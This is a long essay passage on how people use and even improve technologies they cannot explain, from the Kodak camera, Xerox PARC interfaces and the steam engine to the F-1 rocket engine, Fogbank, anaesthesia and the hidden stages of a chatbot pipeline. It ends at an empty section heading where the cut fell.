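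Other people's knowledge can also inflate someone's sense of understanding. Sloman and Rabb told volunteers about invented natural phenomena and said that scientists either did or did not understand them. In the fourth experiment, with 257 people, they cut back the description and reminded participants that a description is not an explanation. People still rated their understanding higher when they believed scientists had an explanation, at 2.10 against 1.90 (Brown University, 2016). The difference is small, but participants had learned nothing about how the phenomenon worked. Since most people know that engineers understand their kitchen appliances, they may similarly overestimate their own understanding of them, whatever the appliances look like.

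*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) applied these ideas to artificial intelligence. Participants without technical training saw how much each piece of information had raised or lowered a model's individual predictions, and had to work out from these cases how the model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding declined when the researchers examined it, in research that included a supervised study with 40 participants and an online one with 107. This decline raises the same questions about standards as the decline for zippers. Even so, the study addresses a real risk that people will treat accurate explanations of a few decisions as an explanation of the whole system.

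*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get. People may feel that they know what they could easily look up, or mistake a shallow answer from an AI for a deep one. Earlier experiments with internet searches make the first of these errors plausible. The rest of the prediction is an argument about where the technology is heading. A chatbot that asked its users to explain things back might weaken the illusions instead.

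### People who ought to know better

Experience helped Lawson's cyclists, but Fisher and Keil, in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), found that experts were more confident about explaining a wide range of things and were then surprised by the limits of their explanations. The results depended on the type of expertise. People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics that were merely familiar, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied at college.

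Fisher and Keil traced the problem to forgetting. People remember that they once knew a subject in detail but do not notice how much they have forgotten. A graduate who last looked at the equations for an electric motor ten years ago may be worse at judging how well they understand the motor than someone who never learned the equations.

This applies to makers only up to a point. An engineer who works on motors every day keeps refreshing the relevant knowledge and soon hears about mistakes. With other parts of the same product, the engineer may be more like the graduate, and colleagues could then trust an explanation that the engineer can no longer back up. Evidence from workplaces is needed to test this. Even engineers who overestimate what they can explain may still understand far more than anyone else.

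### A wheel that got faster

Experiments on makers test whether people can improve a device without understanding it. In the best known, which Scientific American covered in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Derex and colleagues gave French university students a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. The students earned more money for faster wheels.

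Two properties determine how fast the wheel goes. The first is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard the wheel is to set spinning. Placing the weights closer to the axle lowers it. The second is the position of its centre of mass, which gives the wheel a better start if it is high and slightly forward. Moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia, so the best arrangement is a compromise.

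There were 14 chains of five students, and each student had five attempts. Each student after the first began by seeing the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. After their attempts, students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would tie. Five of the pairs tested inertia and five tested the centre of mass.

On the last attempt of the first student in each chain, the average speed was 123.6 metres an hour. By the end of the chain it was 145.7, which closed more than two-thirds of the gap to the best possible speed of around 154. Understanding did not improve. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers out of ten and the last averaged 4.5, where guessing would give 3.3.

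Derex and colleagues also ran 14 chains in which each student could write a short theory for the next. Speeds rose at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, only six both, and 18 something irrelevant. Students with a theory about inertia mostly tried balanced, compact wheels. They did better on the inertia questions and worse on the others, while students with a theory about the centre of mass showed the reverse. A half-correct theory seems to have kept students from trying arrangements that would have shown what it left out.

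These chains resemble search more than design, in that people keep what scores well whether or not they can say why. But the students also had useful hunches. In both versions they tended to place the centre of mass in the part of the wheel where it helped. The experimenters think such hunches sped up progress, but could not tell whether they came from school physics, everyday experience or some built-in sense of how objects move.

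### Objections to the wheel experiment

Derex and colleagues tested two accounts of why humans have such good tools. The "cognitive niche" account is that people reason about causes better than other animals do. According to the "cultural niche" account, people copy what works and keep small improvements, so a tool can improve beyond anyone's understanding of it. The results favour the second account, but less decisively than a headline about technology without understanding suggests.

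Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, praised the experiment but told Scientific American that it did not necessarily contradict the cognitive view. People can understand something imperfectly, and the students avoided changes that would have reduced both the wheel's acceleration and its speed. Their test scores, which were modest at every stage but better than guessing, support Morin's point.

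François Osiurak and colleagues made a more direct challenge in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They argue that people improve tools partly through technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects affect one another. When they repeated part of the wheel experiment, understanding rose along with speed.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. In the original experiment, the estimated change in test scores ranged from a loss of 0.34 to a gain of 0.25 correct answers with each new student. Over four handovers, a gain at the top of that range would add up to one question out of ten. A ten-question test with 14 people at each position in the chain could easily miss a modest improvement. Finding that speed and understanding rise together does not show that understanding made the wheels faster, because later students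 inherit better wheels and may learn some physics from looking at them.

The experiment also gave students little chance to build up understanding, since each one was new, had five attempts and then left. The theories passed on to them were mostly poor, so the experiment shows little about what effect a correct theory would have had. An engineer who knew about both inertia and the centre of mass would probably not have needed 25 attempts. It is fairer to conclude that people can make a simple device much better with only a partial understanding of it, and that how much their understanding contributes is still disputed.

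### Hadza bow makers

Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) introduces a study of people who make tools for a living, unlike the students who spent only twenty minutes with an unfamiliar wheel. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood examined what the Hadza of northern Tanzania, many of whom live by hunting and gathering, know about the bows they make.

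Bow making involves many trade-offs. A stiffer bow, for example, can shoot an arrow faster but takes more strength to draw. In one study, Hadza bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, though their bows work well. They seemed to make some important design choices by following cultural norms about how a bow should be.

Earlier reports had described certain Hadza as especially skilled or knowledgeable, but the researchers found no individuals who knew significantly more than the others about bow making, and no statistical evidence that knowledge increased with age. An engineer who designs a microwave oven's door can ask a colleague about the magnetron. Hadza bow makers may therefore have had no such colleague to ask about what they didn't know, although different people could still have known different things.

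This is better evidence about makers than the wheel experiment, because the technology is real and its makers depend on it. It also supports a middle position between the two views of human tools, since the bow makers plainly reason about some of what they do and follow tradition for the rest. The interviews may also understate what the makers know, because a person can feel that a piece of wood is too stiff without being able to say what would happen if it were thinner.

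Both studies show that the people who improve or make a device can lack knowledge that someone else has. Neither study could have found a device that nobody understands, because Derex and colleagues needed to know how the wheel worked to mark the students' answers, and Harris and colleagues needed to know the mechanics of bows to recognise which trade-offs the makers had missed. Examples of devices that worked when no one could explain them have to come from history.

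## Products made simple for buyers, from the Kodak to the chatbot

Experiments on users cannot show why a maker gave a device few controls. The company that made the early Kodak cameras, the first of which appeared in 1888, was unusually frank about its reasons in its advertisements and manuals.

### The Kodak camera

Before the Kodak, photographers used glass plates in large cameras that needed a tripod, according to *Explore & Learn* (1999). George Eastman's camera was small enough to hold in the hand and took a roll of flexible film. George Eastman Museum's *Kodak camera* lists three steps for using it: pulling up a string to ready the shutter, pressing a button to take the picture, and turning a key to wind on the film. The camera had no viewfinder, according to The Public Domain Review's *Kodak No.1 Circular Snapshots*, so the owner aimed it at the subject. The price of $25, about $625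 in 2017 money, included film for 100 pictures.

After the last picture, the owner sent the whole camera to Eastman's factory in Rochester, New York. For $10 the company developed the film, printed the photographs and loaded a new roll, according to *The Original Kodak*. By November 1889 the company was advertising this service with the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest."

Eastman Company's *The Kodak Manual*, written for a model called the No. 4 that took larger pictures, describes this arrangement as a "division of labor". Customers needed no darkroom and had no work "except merely making the exposure". For those who wanted to do the rest themselves, the manual also explains the work that the factory had taken over:

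1. In a dark room with an orange lamp, cut the film into separate pictures and soak them in water.
2. Pour on a developer made of pyrogallic acid, two soda compounds and water. In about ten minutes it blackens the parts of the film that light has reached.
3. Rinse the negative and leave it in an alum solution for a minute or two.
4. Put it in a fixing bath for about ten minutes, to dissolve the silver that light has not reached.
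5. Wash it in at least six changes of water, ten minutes apart, then soak it in diluted glycerine to stop it curling, and pin it up to dry.

Developing the film takes about an hour and a half before drying and produces only negatives, which the customer still has to print. It also takes judgment, since according to the manual, customers can tell only from experience when a negative is dense enough.

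Owners of the No. 4 still had plenty to do even if they sent their film to Rochester. They had to choose one of ten distances on a focusing dial and one of four lens openings, hold the camera level and steady, and keep the sun behind them. Indoors, they timed the exposure with a watch. The manual recommends 4 seconds for a white room with several windows on a sunny day, and 5 minutes 20 seconds for a dark room with one window on a dull day. Yet Eastman Company's 1890 advertisement *New Kodak Cameras* offered photography "without the least knowledge of the art" and claimed that taking a picture consisted simply of pressing a button. The advertisement may have misled some buyers, although the dials on the No. 4 suggested otherwise.

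Eastman clearly simplified photography for his customers' sake, but he also wanted their repeat business. In June 1889 the Eastman Dry Plate and Film Co. advertised that it was the only manufacturer of film and guaranteed the film only in its own patented apparatus. The service that saved customers trouble also brought in another $10 for every hundred pictures, two-fifths of the price of the camera.

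Kodak owners had few illusions about the work behind their photographs. Kodak mentioned "the rest" in its slogan, added "or you can do it yourself" in an 1890 advertisement, and printed the recipes in the manual. Even customers who didn't understand the chemistry knew that someone in Rochester did. The makers also seem to have understood their product reasonably well, since they replaced the first model's shutter, which was unreliable and expensive to manufacture, within about a year.

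### The user illusion

The designers of the modern computer screen used the word "illusion" themselves. In the 1970s Alan Kay led a group at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, that worked on overlapping windows, icons and menus. UCSB's *User Interface* quotes Kay recalling that the group coined the phrase "user illusion" for what it had in mind when designing an interface, and liked its connotations of "the stage, theatrics, and magic".

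Kay (1989) writes in *User Interface* that the FLEX machine, an earlier computer Kay helped design, already had multiple windows and a pointing device, but its interface "repelled end users". Kay then read the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who held that people think by doing, through images and through symbols. PARC's interface provided for all three, with a mouse for doing, icons and windows for images, and the programming language Smalltalk for symbols. The group needed about five years and experiments with hundreds of users to produce a practical design.

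This is good evidence that the designers simplified the computer for its users, but much weaker evidence that they wanted to keep people away from the machinery. Kay had watched schoolchildren write programs in Logo, a language for beginners, and concluded that computer literacy meant being able to make one's own tools as well as use other people's.

Some of PARC's simplifications hid nothing. Earlier text editors had separate modes for inserting and replacing text, and users had to keep track of which one they were in. Kay wrote a small editor in which every edit replaced whatever was selected. His colleague Larry Tesler already had the idea working in another editor. A selection could be of any length, including the zero-length gap between two characters, so users inserted a word by replacing a gap with it and deleted a word by replacing it with nothing. Three operations became one in the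 code as well as for the user, and the whole program fitted on a page.

Time-sharing was closer to a stage illusion. In *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series*, Kay describes how a computer costing several million dollars could work on one person's job for a couple of seconds, then on another's. This let it serve twenty or thirty people without the wait bothering them. But engineers found it extremely difficult to make the response times reliable. The illusion leaked as Spolsky's internet connection did, through delays that users could not explain. Kay says this problem drove the development of personal computers in the 1960s.

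### Two meanings of "transparent"

Apple brought windows and icons to a mass market in 1984 with the Macintosh. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers, argued in The American Prospect that "transparent" then changed meaning. In 1980, calling a computer transparent meant that users could inspect its workings, as they might open the hood of a car. Macintosh users called their computers transparent because the icons made it easy to see what to do. Psychologists later met the same ambiguity when they asked people how well they understood a zipper, which could mean knowing how it works or knowing how to use it.

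Turkle's main example is an exhibit at Boston's Computer Museum, a giant computer that visitors could walk through. In the first version, which opened in 1990, visitors began with a program that found the shortest route between two cities. They could then follow a typed command through several layers of software down to the patterns of electrons on a chip. Oliver Strimpel, who had proposed the exhibit, wanted the next version to explain the layers better. His younger staff preferred to explain what each component was for, and the new exhibit left out the algorithm for finding the route.

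Turkle sees this as a sign that people had stopped caring what lay beneath the screen, but some details in the article suggest otherwise. The museum's own research found that many visitors to the original exhibit had missed the idea of layers, even though the exhibit showed them the mechanism. Children in its focus groups still wanted to know what "happened" when they touched a key, even after years of computers with simple screens.

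A physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave Turkle a more worrying example. Simulation programs had become so complex that students bought them instead of writing them, and if a program's assumptions were flawed, the students would not know where to look. Students can write a good essay without being able to explain their word processor, but when they report a simulation's results as physics, they are relying on its assumptions being right.

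Rushkoff (2022) generalizes such worries in *Don't Hide the Tech*, arguing that the more user-friendly an interface is, the more opaque it is. Kay's text editor is a counterexample, because it became both easier to use and easier to explain. Rushkoff is more convincing when he argues that Facebook's friendly design suggested it was there to help people make friends, although the company had quite different priorities. People can be wrong about a product's purpose whether or not they understand its code, and if the design encourages that mistake, its simplicity is misleading.

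### Whether things should be easy

The philosopher Albert Borgmann objected to easy technology for another reason. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he compared a wood-burning stove with central heating. Someone has to cut the wood and tend the fire, and the household gathers around the stove. Central heating warms every room at once and requires almost no work. A device like this provides a good, which Borgmann called a commodity, and conceals the machinery that produces it. He called this pattern the *device paradigm*. The concealment is part of the device's appeal, since people want the warmth without having to deal with the furnace.

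The Kodak fits the pattern quite well, with photographs as the commodity and the Rochester factory as the machinery. But Borgmann's complaint is about what people lose when they no longer need skill or effort, and he could be right even if they had no false beliefs. A family with central heating, for example, usually knows there is a boiler somewhere. People can also lose one skill and gain another. Most Kodak owners never learned to develop film, but they took pictures, which many of them would not otherwise have done.

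The designer Don Norman argues in *Simplicity Is Not the Answer* (ACM Interactions, 2008) that people who ask for simple products want capable products that do not frustrate them. A garage door opener needs only one button because it does so little, he says, but nobody wants a one-button phone or a piano with fewer keys. Norman thinks the debate rests on a logical mistake, because even if simplicity makes a product easy to use, a product can be easy to use without being simple.

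Norman's remedy is to make complexity understandable. Designers can divide a machine's functions into groups, as some combined printers and scanners do, and make it obvious what each control does. Most importantly, they can give users a coherent conceptual model, an idea of what is happening and what to expect next. This seems sensible, although the column gives only examples, without measurements. It also leaves open how closely the model has to match the machinery. A user might have a workable idea of "sending a page to the printer" that is little like what the electronics do. A product that Norman would call understandable may therefore be transparent only in the Macintosh sense.

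In *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?* (2023), Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft and two British universities, questions whether ease of use should be a goal. He traces what he calls the "doctrine of simplicity" to particular events in the history of software. In the 1980s and 1990s, most programs came with manuals and changed at most once a year, so learning one was worth the time. Then the web led people to expect software to be as easy to use as a document. After the dot-com crash of 2000, designers attributed part of Google's success to its bare home page. Constant updates later made it risky to spend time learning a feature that might disappear.

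Research methods also encouraged simple design, according to Sarkar. A single laboratory session is easier to run than a year-long study, and short tests favour whatever people can learn quickly. A standard questionnaire with over 14,000 citations includes the statement "I thought the system was easy to use". Sarkar prefers "negotiated complexity" for software with many features, because designs that rule out learning also limit what people can do. Graphical interfaces, for example, let people operate programs but rarely let them describe new behaviour, which still takes a programmer.

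Sarkar makes a good case that ease is a choice with drawbacks. The account of where the doctrine came from is less convincing, because Eastman was selling cameras on the same promise about a century before the web, long before software gave businesses new reasons to make things easy for buyers.

### One message to a chatbot

A chatbot can look simpler than a Kodak because its user needs only a box to type in. But if someone asks it whether a microwave oven from the 1970s is safe to use, the question may pass through several stages that the screen does not show before an answer appears.

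First, the developer's software places the question in a longer text. This text usually begins with a *system prompt*, the developer's instructions for how the chatbot should behave. The user does not normally see it, although some companies publish theirs. Anthropic, for instance, has posted system prompts for its Claude apps in its release notes since 2024.

The software may also choose which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its announcement described a "router" that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer. Smaller versions took over when users reached their usage limits. The router broke down soon after the launch, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users could see that the answers were worse, but not that a router was choosing the model.

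Such arrangements also make it harder to tell what a chatbot test has measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that its scores for two leading products, Fable 5 and Sol, are for "deployed systems with fallbacks". A fallback is usually a second model that steps in when the first cannot answer or is not allowed to, so these scores can reflect more than one model.

For the question about the oven, the system may then search the web and add passages it finds, perhaps including the FDA's safety advice, to the text the model reads. When Anthropic introduced web search for Claude in March 2025, it promised citations so that people could check the sources. Citations help, but they do not show which pages the search left out.

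Separate programs may check the question and the answer. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model, including classifiers that monitor its inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A question about an old microwave oven should pass through such a filter without the user noticing it.

Finally, many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of this reasoning and hid the original. (Even the original may not be a faithful explanation of the answer.) The company said it had weighed the user's experience, its own competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the hidden text. Only the first of these concerns making the product simple for users. As with Eastman's patented film, the company's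 own documents show a commercial motive as well as a helpful one.

The chatbot's simple interface could mislead users more easily than the Kodak's. A question may pass through a router, a search engine and a filter, but users who see one box and one product name may naturally assume that a single model reads the question and answers from what it knows. That mistake matters to anyone trying to work out why an answer was wrong. A survey would be needed to find out how many users make it.

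### What developers withhold and what they do not know

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best overall record of what developers disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's main model from the first half of 2025. Two of the indicators cover whether a company publishes a default system prompt and whether users can see the text a model generates before its answer. These belong to a group of four about how the model should behave. Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs met all four, OpenAI, Google and xAI met three, and Mistral met none. No indicator covers which documents a chatbot retrieves.

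In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), overall scores ranged from 95 for IBM down to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but that fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% the year before. The researchers compiled the missing reports for six companies, including Anthropic, themselves.

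A low score does not show whether a company is keeping a secret or does not know the answer. Some of the detailed results help to separate the two:

| Information | What companies disclosed | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the final training run | Only IBM and Writer gave a figure | Withheld |
| Main sources of licensed training data | Only IBM named them | Withheld |
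| Overlap between training data and test questions | No company gave adequate figures | Withheld, or never measured |
| How business customers use the model | IBM and Writer said they lacked key information | Known to the customers |

Computing power is the clearest case of withholding. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies know how much they used to train each model and could publish the figures straight away. A company that pays for training data must also know whom it pays. Wan and colleagues suggest that firms keep quiet about data because of copyright lawsuits, and about computing because they see it as a competitive advantage, neither of which has anything to do with sparing users unnecessary detail.

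IBM shows that a company can publish far more. It put the cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final training run. IBM may have less to lose than the companies with the most popular chatbots, and it sells mainly to businesses. The four companies that do so scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. One explanation Wan and colleagues offer is that a business building a product on a model takes on the model's risks and so asks for details, while ordinary consumers have less use for them. Four companies are too few to prove this, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

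Overlap between training and test data is harder to classify. If the training data included the test questions, a model's score may exaggerate its ability. But a company must both measure the overlap and disclose it to earn credit on this indicator, so a zero could mean either secrecy or ignorance. Companies also earn credit in the index if they admit they lack a piece of information and name whoever has it. For example, a developer that rents its computers may depend on the cloud provider for figures on energy use. A developer can therefore get a full score on a topic without knowing everything the index covers on it.

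None of the indicators tests whether a developer can explain its model's answers. IBM's score of 95 measures how much it has told the public, and would be the same whether or not its engineers could say why Granite gives one answer and not another. Five of the companies publish their models' weights, but two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26 overall because they disclosed little about how they had made or tested the models.

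## Machines that worked before anyone could explain them

In December 2017, machine-learning researchers argued in public about how well they understand their own methods. Ali Rahimi of Google told the audience at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He was accepting an award for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong.

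In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that inventions have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them. His examples were the telescope and optics, the steam engine and thermodynamics, the airplane and aerodynamics, radio and information theory, and the computer and computer science. Theorists prefer simple problems, he wrote, and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. He compared complaining about the missing theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who explained it. He also thought Rahimi's demand for theory was dangerous, because a similar demand had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years even though they worked.

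The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that by "alchemy" they meant a method that produces practical results, and that they wanted better experiments more than theorems. They thought too many researchers simply tried things until a score improved. One of their examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training. They admired how well it worked but admitted they did not understand it. They also complained that people adjust their networks to suit the usual training method, so a method that fits the training examples better and faster can do worse on new ones.

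Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* takes its title from LeCun's comparison of theorists to someone who looks for lost keys only where the light is good. The post agrees with him about practical work but points out that people who want to understand the terrain may do well to start with the part they can see.

### The steam engine

LeCun's best example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built the first successful piston steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder below the piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston pulled down one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods.

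Newcomen had no theory of heat, but others had worked out part of the physics. Experimenters had measured atmospheric pressure in the previous century, and in 1690 Denis Papin had described a piston that steam raised and the atmosphere pushed back down. Historians do not know whether Newcomen had heard of this work. Anyone who knew of it could calculate the engine's greatest possible force by multiplying the area of the piston by the pressure of the air. Within about ten years, Henry Beighton had published a table of the cylinder sizes needed for mines of different depths.

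Nobody could calculate how much coal an engine ought to need, so in about 1770 the civil engineer John Smeaton measured how well existing engines used it. He compared them by their *duty*, the number of pounds of water they could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. Fifteen engines around Newcastle averaged about 5.6 million. Smeaton then built a small engine at home and ran more than a hundred trials on it, changing one condition at a time. A full-sized engine he designed from the results reached about 9.5 million. A bushel of coal weighed 84 pounds, so by modern figures for the energy in coal, he had raised the share of heat that became useful work from roughly 0.7% to 1.1%, though he had no way of knowing how low that was.

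In the winter of 1763, Watt, an instrument maker for the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine when he noticed that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. The cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder, and much of the next steam condensed as it reheated the metal. Watt also found that steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. This puzzled him until his friend Joseph Black explained latent heat, the heat that water absorbs when it turns to steam. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. He later denied that Black's theory had given him the idea, but said that Black's way of reasoning and experimenting had helped. Watt's firm charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal they saved compared with a Newcomen engine,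 which only makes sense if both sides trusted the measurements.

In 1824 Carnot, a French engineer, asked whether such improvements had a limit. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to move heat from a cold body to a hot one. Suppose another engine could get more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures. It could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the hot body and still have some work left over. That would be perpetual motion, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can do better than the ideal one, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

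1 − T(cold) / T(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, this is 1 − 313/373, or about 16%. Smeaton's improved engine had reached about a fifteenth of that. With steam at 180°C the limit rises to 31%, which helps explain why engines that use hotter, high-pressure steam can do better.

Carnot reached the right limit even though he wrongly treated heat as a fluid that passes through the engine without being used up. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected this around 1850. Engineers in Cornwall had adopted high-pressure steam before Carnot's book appeared. From 1811 a monthly report listed the duty of the county's pumping engines, so everyone could see whose was best, and the average roughly tripled by the 1840s. Carnot's theory had little to do with this, since few engineers read it at first. Rudolf Diesel did start from Carnot's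 limit when he designed his engine in the 1890s, although the version that worked differed a good deal from his plan.

LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics, by more than a century. But Smeaton and Watt improved it with the kind of controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht wanted more of. Smeaton and Watt's work is a good argument against waiting for a theory, and against tinkering without trying to find out why a change helps.

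### Two thousand tests of a rocket engine

By the 1960s engineers understood thermodynamics and had a well-developed theory of how fluids move, but they could not calculate whether the F-1, the engine used in the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, would destroy itself.

Each F-1 engine burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. These entered the combustion chamber through the injector, a metal plate a metre across, whose rings of small holes made the jets collide and break up into droplets. A small rise in pressure on one side of the chamber could make the fuel there burn faster, which raised the pressure further. The resulting wave could spin around the chamber about 500 times a second. Oefelein and Yang (1993) report in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* that such waves started by themselves in 20 of the 44 full-scale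 injector tests from January 1959 to May 1960, with pressure swings that grew larger than the chamber's average pressure. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine programme, recalls in NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon* that the waves burned through the chamber in milliseconds.

In October 1962 NASA and the engine's manufacturer, Rocketdyne, began an all-out effort called Project First. It accounted for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development. Engineers tried 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are copper dividers that stick out from the plate and split its surface into compartments. Counting smaller variations, they tried 210 injector designs, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*.

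Even an engine that ran smoothly might become unstable on its next flight. To find out whether it could recover, the engineers set off a bomb containing less than a gram of explosive inside the running engine. The explosion briefly changed the pressure by about as much as its average value. The engineers then timed how long the pressure waves took to die away, with a limit of 45 milliseconds.

At first the waves lasted until someone shut off the fuel. Enlarging the fuel holes in one injector from 4.2 to 5.8 millimetres cut the average recovery time to 183 milliseconds, though individual tests ranged from 10 to 530. With still larger holes, and fuel jets that met farther from the plate, the average fell to 27 milliseconds. On later injectors, angling the oxygen jets next to the baffles away from the baffles cut the time from about 60 milliseconds to under 13. Oefelein and Yang consider this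 the most important single change.

The engineers had reasons for trying these things. Experiments at Princeton had shown that burning close to the plate helped sustain the waves. Larger holes make larger droplets, which take longer to evaporate and so burn farther away. But at first the engineers could not tell whether the wider jets or the slower fuel made the difference. They could only guess why the baffles helped, because most of the burning took place beyond them and the number of compartments had no consistent effect on recovery times.

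NASA gives most of the credit to the baffles, which were necessary but not enough without the changes to the jets. No injector without baffles ever recovered reliably from a bomb. But the test records show that two of the three designs at the start of Project First already had baffles, and both were unstable. In one, the waves were weaker than in the same design without baffles, but they started by themselves more often. In the other, the waves reached about four times the chamber's average pressure.

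Between 1967 and 1973, 65 of these engines launched 13 rockets without any instability. That record alone is limited evidence of safety, because even if one engine in 22 became unstable on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no instability in 65 engines. At that rate, with five engines on each rocket, about one launch in five would have been in danger. The bomb tests gave much better evidence because they created the feared disturbance on purpose, much as aircraft certification includes tests of deliberate failures. In 1993 Oefelein and Yang still found this kind of instability hard to predict and considered full-scale test data the best source of information for designing new engines.

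Like the students in the wheel experiment, Rocketdyne's engineers kept what scored well, but the engineers knew far more about what to try next. They ended up with a reliable engine but no theory from which they could have designed it.

### A material that was too pure

A product that passes its tests can still depend on something its makers have not noticed. This happened with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, an American warhead for submarine missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, decided to make more Fogbank to refurbish old W76s.

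The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 nuclear warhead. The NNSA had kept few records, nearly all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. The NNSA spent $69 million on the resulting problems, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

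Los Alamos National Laboratory explained part of the trouble in its own journal in 2009, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records and built a modern plant to carry it out. The new Fogbank did not work properly in the warhead because it lacked an impurity that the original process had left in. The original makers had not realised that this impurity was essential. Staff had to change the new process to make the product as impure as before. Better records might not have prevented the problem, because people rarely write down a condition that they do not know matters.

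The NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had met the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process, made worse by retirements. This may be partly compatible with the GAO's account, if the agency had a written recipe that left out something essential. In another post, the Center argues that the GAO's findings point to poor planning and management. The new plant opened about a year late, and the NNSA had taken money away from the pilot plant, where later work showed that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product. Because the material is secret, outsiders cannot check how much each cause contributed to the delay.

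### Anaesthesia

General anaesthesia has gone without a full explanation for longer than the steam engine did. William Morton demonstrated ether to surgeons in Boston in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the stronger it is, which suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics could block a protein even with no membrane present, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals.

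Researchers now have good evidence that propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, works largely by strengthening the effect of GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells. Ketamine acts mainly on different receptors. Anaesthetic gases affect several proteins, and researchers still disagree about how much each matters and how changes in individual cells make a person unconscious. Even so, anaesthetists can choose doses well. For gases, they start from the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon makes a cut, allow for age and other drugs, and watch the patient throughout.

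### The rest of LeCun's list

Optics only partly supports LeCun. Dutch spectacle makers were building telescopes by 1608, before any European had published the exact law of how light bends in glass. But scholars had studied lenses and refraction for centuries, and the theory of the telescope soon followed. In 1611 Johannes Kepler used an approximate rule for small angles to work out, on paper, a telescope with two convex lenses, which gives a wider view.

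Flight is a better example, although the Wright brothers relied on measurement rather than luck. When they flew in 1903, no one had a theory of lift that could help design a wing. Their early gliders had produced much less lift than they expected, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes. They also found that a standard figure for air pressure, which dated back to a paper by Smeaton, was about 50% too high. Their own measurements let them predict the lift of their next glider fairly well.

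Whether radio and the computer came before their theories depends on which theory is meant, and LeCun picks the later one in both cases. Guglielmo Marconi was sending radio messages half a century before Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948. But James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz had produced them in a laboratory before Marconi began. Most of computer science is younger than the electronic computer, but in 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation, about a decade before engineers built one.

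### When theory came first

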